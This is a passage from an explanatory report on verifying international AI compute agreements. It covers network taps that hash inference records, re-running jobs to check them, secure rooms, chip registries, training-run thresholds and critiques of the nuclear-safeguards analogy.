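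The low-trust draft therefore proposes evidence that can identify every forward pass, such as the one that produces the next token of an answer. This turns computing use into a set of items, because each record can have its own identity. Inspectors can draw records at random and check whether they are what the operator says they are.

They also need to know that nobody has altered the record since the job ran. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to construct other data with the same hash. An operator can hand over the hash to commit to the record without revealing it. Like a seal, the hash exposes tampering, because an altered record no longer matches it.

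### One record from network tap to disclosure

A customer's question to a chatbot reaches a pod, a self-contained group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, through the pod's link to the rest of the data centre. In the low-trust draft's design, an optical splitter made of fused glass fibre, with no electronics, copies the light on this link to a network tap. The tap receives a continuous stream in which the question is mixed with staff logins, file transfers and other customers' requests. It hashes this stream in small groups of data packets, without detecting where the question begins or ends. The tap has fixed circuits instead of software, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit.

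The tap sends the hashes to the inspectors over a fibre, and another splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. A compromised tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back, then forwards it in batches. Both sides keep the hashes, and the operator also keeps the original data and a manifest listing which hashes belong to which request.

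Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and send their choice to a secure room in the data centre, over a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. The operator has to supply the matching data. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers with no outside network connection, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, and reruns the model on that question.

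A cluster that reruns recorded calculations to check them may need fast AI chips, even if nobody fully trusts those chips. A much simpler computer can give such a chip the input but withhold the recorded output, so the chip has to do the calculation to match it.

Software in the room then checks whether the model was approved and whether the request broke any rules. If the clusters agree, a result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the result may be only the hashes that passed. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate. They would also need to agree on how many such failures to tolerate, because a dishonest cluster could leak one bit of secret information with each one it deliberately caused.

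*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps that could sit deeper in the data centre, between servers or even between individual chips. These would record data and some of the kernels, the small programs that the chips run. Inspectors could re-run a sample of kernels and check that the records fit the declared code and nothing else, though nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this check. Taps between chips would require changes to some of the industry's most advanced and closely guarded hardware. Taps between servers are easier to install, but at 100 gigabytes a second, one would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. If the operator encrypts the traffic, the secure computers that analyse it will need the key.

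### Which records to re-run

As with servers, if 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whether the operator has a million records or a billion. But in the low-trust draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be about 17 million false records a day.

Records also vary greatly in how much computing they cover. For training, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests re-running the segment between two successive saved copies of the model, which could take far more computing than re-running a chatbot's answer. Suppose an operator has a million answer records, which account for 10% of its accelerator-hours, and 100 training-segment records, which account for the other 90%. If every record were equally likely to be chosen, a sample of 3,000 would include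 only 0.3 training records on average. Inspectors should therefore give records that claim more hours a higher chance of selection.

Training records are also harder to check because an operator might be able to construct one that passes a re-run test without doing the declared run. The test re-runs a segment to confirm that the declared code and data lead from one saved model to the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists further tests to prevent such forgery. For example, the starting values and data order should be verifiably random, and each saved model should show signs of having memorised its most recent training data. Researchers have tried such defences only in limited experiments, and a random order cannot be fixed in advance when a model generates its own data during training.

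### Calculations that do not repeat exactly

An honest operator could fail the test if the same job gave a slightly different result the second time. AI chips round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant figures gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it rounds down after each addition, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Thousands of processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time.

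The operator can solve much of this problem by recording the conditions under which the job ran. The low-trust draft lists the model of chip, the exact model parameters, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and the batch size, which is how many requests the chips processed together. During inference, only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. If the model chooses words at random, the operator also has to record the seed, the number that determines those choices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests another solution, converting the model to whole numbers, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order.

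A commenter on the low-trust draft objected that exact repetition would require re-engineering the whole software stack, and that the cost would drive both honest and forbidden work to unmonitored chips. The draft's author replied that several widely used inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, so exact repetition is possible in at least some training. It is less clear whether every developer could afford it. Inspectors could accept small differences instead, but they would have to decide how much difference is normal, which brings measurement error back into the check.

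### Keeping secrets and storing records

Governments face a similar problem with nuclear warheads, because inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. The low-trust draft cites two systems, CIVET and TRIS, that analyse a warhead's radiation behind an information barrier. CIVET shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. The secure room would do the same for AI, but with much more complicated computers. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is why, under the design, each side checks the other's computers instead of both having to trust the same one.

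Under this design, confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. The secure room might need only three racks, so the operator could guard it much more closely than the whole building. The operator would need to do so because the inspectors' computers in the room would handle customers' data and the model, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the room. They let an operator prove mathematically that a particular calculation produced a particular result without revealing the private data used. In one experiment that the low-trust draft cites, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, a rate of about 108 proofs a day. If 100 GPUs made proofs for a day without a failure, that would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the work broke the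 rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same number of proofs would take about ten times as many GPUs. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so they do not yet exactly reproduce the rounding in ordinary AI calculations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that keeping users' data would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing it. The harder problem is that some customers, such as hospitals or intelligence services, do not want the AI company to keep their data. Large customers could store their own records and produce them on request. Inspectors could also choose hashes at random soon after the jobs ran, so the operator would need to keep only the matching data. But if they chose while a job was still running, the operator might be able to adapt its behaviour.

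### Jobs that leave no record

Even if every record the inspectors sample is genuine, the operator could have run another job on the same chips and left it out of the records. Re-running declared work does not reveal the omitted job, just as sampling listed chips does not find unlisted ones.

One remedy is the balance of accelerator-hours, which would leave the hidden job's hours unexplained. This brings back the uncertainty about utilisation, but good records can reduce it. The details inspectors need to repeat a job, such as the batch size and how the work was divided among chips, also help them calculate how long the job should have taken. The low-trust draft proposes comparing a simulation of the hardware with the number of tokens the hardware produced.

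The other remedy is to control the pod physically so that the tapped link is the only way in or out. A hidden job then cannot receive instructions or deliver results without leaving a trace in the hashes, and inspectors could require the operator to show that everything leaving the pod follows from what went in. Inspectors would have to guard against extra cables, radio signals, sound and signals on the power lines. According to the low-trust draft, keeping such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

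How much protection that gives depends on what the rule forbids. At one kilobit per second, an operator would need about 25 years to smuggle out a model of 100 billion parameters at one byte each. A 3,000-character page of text would take 24 seconds. Physical control could therefore prevent an operator from secretly training a large model in the pod and taking it elsewhere, but it would be much less effective against someone who wanted short answers to forbidden questions.

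A hidden model could also stay inside the pod. To rule this out, inspectors could fill the pod's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the pod returns them all quickly enough, it has little room left for anything else. Filling the pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives hours, and the chips could not do their normal work during that time.

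Neither remedy covers a data centre the inspectors do not know about. When a commenter on the low-trust draft raised this, its author agreed that tracking chips was an essential earlier step and that the design leaves it to others.

### What existed by mid-2026

The complete system was still a design in mid-2026, when the second version of the low-trust draft appeared. Many of the parts already existed in some form. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University had built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it used a programmable switch, and nobody had yet built one with fixed circuits. The draft reports repeating inference exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, using software that was not designed to be fast.

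Memory checks were at an earlier stage. The engineering company Amodo Design had begun experiments on wiping memory, but the author knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could tell one server's memory from another's. Amodo was also studying whether optical splitters would work reliably on the much faster links that carry training data. The author suggests checking inference first, and auditing models after their developers finish training them, until methods for checking training are ready.

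## What each kind of rule demands of inspectors and operators

Inspectors need job records for some rules and only a list of chips for others. The list is enough to check a limit on how many chips someone holds or where the chips are. To check a ceiling on the size of a training run, inspectors must also measure how much the chips are used, unless the site is too small to reach the ceiling. To check a ban on particular kinds of training, they need to see what individual jobs did. Existing laws and one detailed draft treaty contain versions of all four rules.

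### A cap on chips

Under a January 2026 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. One condition caps the total processing performance (TPP) of a product's exports to China and Macau at 50% of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States. The count runs from the date the product first goes on sale to US customers to the date of the application.

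Because both totals cover the same product, the weighting makes no difference. A company that had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers could export up to 200,000 to China. Officials can check compliance from sales records, without visiting a data centre. But the cap limits sales, not holdings, so it doesn't account for chips that Chinese companies make, scrap or buy from smugglers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared site. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or have links between servers totaling more than 25 gigabits per second.

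The cap applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Ten H200s have only the TPP of ten H100s, but their memory, at 141 gigabytes each, totals 1,410 gigabytes and would exceed the cap. An account for this rule therefore has to record each chip's memory, which a TPP total leaves out.

A violation of a cap appears in the books as a surplus. If a site lists 20,000 chips and inspectors count 20,300, material unaccounted for is −300. A careful cheat would keep the extra chips in another building, so the declared account would balance. To find them, the inspectorate would have to compare the ledgers with manufacturers' sales and search for undeclared sites. According to the draft treaty's commentary, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear how easy sites with 1,000 chips would be to find, and sites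 with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

One hidden cluster of 16 H100s would pose little danger, because at 50% utilisation it would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows for a training run. A hundred such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would take about a week. The draft forbids combining clusters in this way, but an account of declared chips would not reveal it.

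### A ban on moving chips

Inspectors checking a ban on moving chips need to know where each chip is, but not what it does. The draft treaty requires any transfer to have 14 days' notice and approval from its technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move. States would submit their first register of chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

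A violation might show up as a shipment that the sender recorded and the receiver did not, or as a listed chip that inspectors cannot find. If the chips can answer remote location checks, a missing reply could reveal the problem sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen trusted computers could run these checks, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

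The number of missing chips that should worry inspectors depends on how long the chips could be gone before anyone noticed. Nuclear inspectors have their significant quantity, and an inspectorate for chips could calculate an equivalent:

Chips that matter = operations in a forbidden run / (operations per accelerator-hour × hours before detection)

At the 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, about 320 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Reaching a limit of 10²⁵ in that time would take about 3,200 chips, and 10²⁶ would take about 32,000. The number of chips needed to reach the limit also determines how many servers inspectors must check. At a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, 320 chips fill 40 servers. Inspectors would have to check about 900 servers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 40 missing, compared with the 296 they needed to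 detect the loss of 1,000 chips.

A ban on moving chips does not stop customers abroad from using them remotely. The United States addressed this in November 2026 with a rule whose stated aim is to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

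Checking this requires a simple account of use that shows which customers had access to which chips. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another. Each customer is below the threshold, but together they have about 14,200,000 TPP. If the limit covers all such customers together, as its wording suggests, the data centre has exceeded it. The limit also applies to the combined computing of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them, so the operator may need one account for several sites.

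A data centre can also cross the threshold after its chips arrive by changing its customers, which would leave the chip ledger unchanged. It is less clear how the threshold applies to chips that customers share over time. If 1,500 H100s served Chinese companies for half of each day, the average would be 750, just below the threshold, but the peak would be nearly twice the threshold. An operator would be wise to record both the average and the peak.

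The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include an end to January's policy on sales to China.

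### A ceiling on the size of a training run

The European Union (above 10²⁵ operations) and California (above 10²⁶) impose duties on developers of large training runs but do not ban the runs. A developer violates such a law by crossing the threshold without taking on the duties, so an account has to show which models crossed it. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require advance approval for runs above 10²². It would also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that existed before the treaty.

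At a small site, the chip account alone may be enough. A site with 100 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, even at 100% utilisation. Inspectors would not need to measure its computing use if they were sure it was not working with other sites. The 100,000-chip site from earlier sections could reach 10²⁵ operations in less than three days, so inspectors would have to measure use there.

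The table applies each threshold to that site. The last column compares the run with the standard error of a monthly account, which is 0.72 million accelerator-hours if the error is 1%.

| Threshold (operations) | Rule | Accelerator-hours | Time using the whole site | Run divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California: extra duties | 69 million | 29 days | 96 |
| 10²⁵ | EU: extra duties | 6.9 million | 2.9 days | 9.6 |
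| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on training runs | 694,000 | 6.9 hours | 0.96 |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models | 69,400 | 42 minutes | 0.1 |
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval needed | 6,940 | 4 minutes | 0.01 |

With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monthly account would almost certainly reveal a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations. It would have only about a one-in-four chance of revealing a run of 10²⁴, and would be practically useless for the two lower thresholds. A daily balance would easily catch a run of 10²⁴ that the operator completed in one day, but would help much less if the operator spread the run over a month.

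A treaty with thresholds this low therefore cannot rely on a balance of hours at its largest sites. The draft provides for other methods, including resident inspectors, limits on the links between chips, and re-runs of declared work. At a site with a few hundred chips, the same percentage error covers far fewer operations, so a balance would be much more useful.

An operator could divide a large run into small ones even if inspectors measured hours perfectly. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could present the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 runs of 10²² each. Under the draft treaty, none of the 58 would be large enough to need approval. The operator could declare all the hours truthfully, leaving no gap in the balance. Inspectors would notice only if they traced the saved models and found that each run started where another had ended.

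Another method is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. A developer could train the larger model above the threshold and release only the smaller one. The larger run would appear in an account of every job at the site, but not in one that covered only released models.

Rules also differ in how they count an operation. The draft treaty counts operations both in the number format the developer chose and as 16-bit equivalents, and uses the higher figure. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a 32-bit run of 6 × 10²³ operations counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and is forbidden. Inspectors must therefore know the number format as well as the total number of operations.

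The thresholds may change. The EU's AI Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them. Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶, whereas Anthropic favours the lower figure. Each tenfold cut in a threshold means inspectors must detect hidden runs that use a tenth as many hours, so an account that is accurate enough for one threshold may not be for a lower one.

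### A ban on certain training at a permitted site

The hardest rule to check is one that allows some training at a site and forbids the rest. In the draft treaty, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may use only techniques from an approved list. Before such a run, the state must submit all the code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They may ask for saved copies of the model during training, but they may not take data or storage devices away.

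Suppose an operator gets approval to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ operations, but uses the same chips for the same number of hours to continue training an older model, which breaks the 10²³ limit. The operator reports the hours correctly but misstates what they were used for, so the chip and hour accounts both balance. The power readings may also look much the same, because both jobs are training.

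To detect a run that starts from an older model, inspectors would have to check that the model's parameters are random at the start, since an older model's parameters already contain what it has learned. They would also have to confirm that the operator ran the approved code, for instance by repeating part of the run. These checks matter because the draft cannot withdraw older models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and anyone can download many of them.

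Exceptions make the descriptions even more important. The draft would let the technical body permit larger runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considered safe. An operator would then have a reason to call a general-purpose model a medical one. Inspectors could not check that label with a meter, so they would have to look at the data and test the model.

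These checks expose far more than a count of chips does. To make them acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Its commentary acknowledges that states might consider this difference in treatment unfair. The arrangement also has a technical drawback, because inspectors could see the least at the sites whose operators have the most to hide.

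### Comparing the accounts

US controls on chip sales come closest to accounting only for chips, and the EU's training threshold comes closest to accounting only for computing use. The draft treaty combines the two approaches. The table compares how an inspectorate might apply each rule.

| | Chips only | Use only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Identity, model, owner and location of each chip; all transfers | Jobs, accelerator-hours and operations | Both, with each job matched to listed chips |
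| **Site access** | Visits to check a random sample of servers | None for cloud billing records; visits to install and read meters | Frequent visits or resident inspectors |
| **Instruments** | Identity checks, speed tests, seals and location checks | Billing logs and power meters; later, counters inside chips | All of these, plus network taps and computers for re-running jobs |
| **Frequency** | Transfers as they happen; a full update about every 90 days | Continuous metering; a balance every day to every month | Continuous metering and frequent balances; approval before some runs |
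| **Secrets exposed** | Size and location of the stock; who supplies it | Customers, size of runs and efficiency of software | Those, and possibly code, data and models |
| **Readiness** | Inspections now; registry and basic location checks after some engineering | Billing records and rough power readings now; secure on-chip counters in 5.5 to 8 years | Basic version now; reliable checks on training need research |
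| **Remaining uncertainty** | What the chips did; chips nobody listed | Whether the account covers every chip; utilisation | Undeclared sites; small runs within the measurement error; false descriptions |

Even with better meters, inspectors who have only a use account cannot calculate how many chip-hours are unexplained, because without a list of chips they do not know how many were available. They can check the jobs a developer declares, but the developer can leave a whole building out of its declaration.

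The readiness estimates come mainly from Ansari's April 2026 review, which sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels: usable now, near-term, needing research, and speculative. Physical inspection and cloud companies' records are usable now, and a chip registry is near-term. On-chip counters and cryptographic proofs of training need research. Ansari judged the levels from published work, so unpublished work at chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

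For on-chip counters, the table adds the development and deployment times that Ansari cites from Aarne and colleagues. If work began in January 2027, the new chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can demand such counters most easily while only a few companies make advanced chips, a period Ansari expects to end around 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. The slower timetable would therefore be too late in the pessimistic case.

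According to the draft treaty's commentary, adding secure hardware to existing chips could take only one to two years if inspectors are already tracking those chips. This is a good reason to start with the chip account. Ansari recommends agreeing on common standards for chip registries now, and warns against laws that assume the missing technology already exists, because nobody could enforce them.

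### Objections to the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear safeguards inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Ian Stewart argued more mildly in 2023 that the IAEA model may not be the best one for regulating AI. These are mainly objections to a model of governance, and they do not show that counting chips or measuring their use would fail.

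*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons responded to suspected violations. The IAEA cannot punish a state by itself. When inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations, the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Negotiations then produced a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States left it two years later. The chemical weapons agency can suspend a state's privileges or remove it as a member, but for tougher penalties it too relies largely on the Security Council and individual governments. After finding Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council.

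An agency for AI would probably face the same problems, and better accounts would not solve them. But Wasil also lists verification as a strength of these agencies, because their inspectors give governments information they can trust. The Iranian case is still a warning about accounts, because whistleblowers revealed the secret programme and the inspections followed.

Other objections do apply to the accounting methods. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that nuclear controls work better because a sharp line separates civil from military programmes. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly this basis. AI has no such line, since the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

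The objection is partly right, but the line between peaceful and military nuclear work is less sharp than the article suggests. The article describes reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, yet Japan built the Rokkasho plant to make reactor fuel. The plant separates plutonium that could also go into bombs, so inspectors have to measure the plutonium and watch how the operator runs the plant, rather than simply check that no separation takes place. A data centre that is allowed to do some kinds of training presents a similar problem. Rokkasho is therefore a relevant precedent, but not an encouraging one, because measurements alone cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity there.

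Ansari also points out that nuclear material is radioactive, so border detectors can pick it up, whereas a crate of AI chips gives off no such signal. Inspectors therefore have less chance of catching a smuggled chip later, which makes the chip account more important. Ansari adds that people can copy a finished model, unlike nuclear material, and send it anywhere. Accounting for chips or hours can't get the model back, so inspectors have to detect a forbidden run before it ends.

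Krawec takes no side on whether AI needs its own IAEA, but observes that critics often reject the idea by judging the organisation as a whole. Krawec instead assesses the agency's tools one at a time, and the ratings vary widely. Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, the most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission.

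Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can already give the IAEA more information than they have to, and more often, and AI companies could publish summaries of the computing they use. The hardware inventory, the only one of the three that would serve as a chip account, gets the lowest rating because no authority can yet demand it. The reply to the critics therefore only partly succeeds, because a technically sound tool can still depend on the kind of institution they doubt.

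But that institution could be national. Besides laboratory tests, the US government's January rule already requires exporters who seek approval to list remote users from China and several other countries. Ansari suggests the Financial Action Task Force as a model for coordinating such regulators. Its member states agree on common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. National regulators could keep chip accounts in the same way, but rival governments would then have to trust each other's regulators or send their own inspectors.
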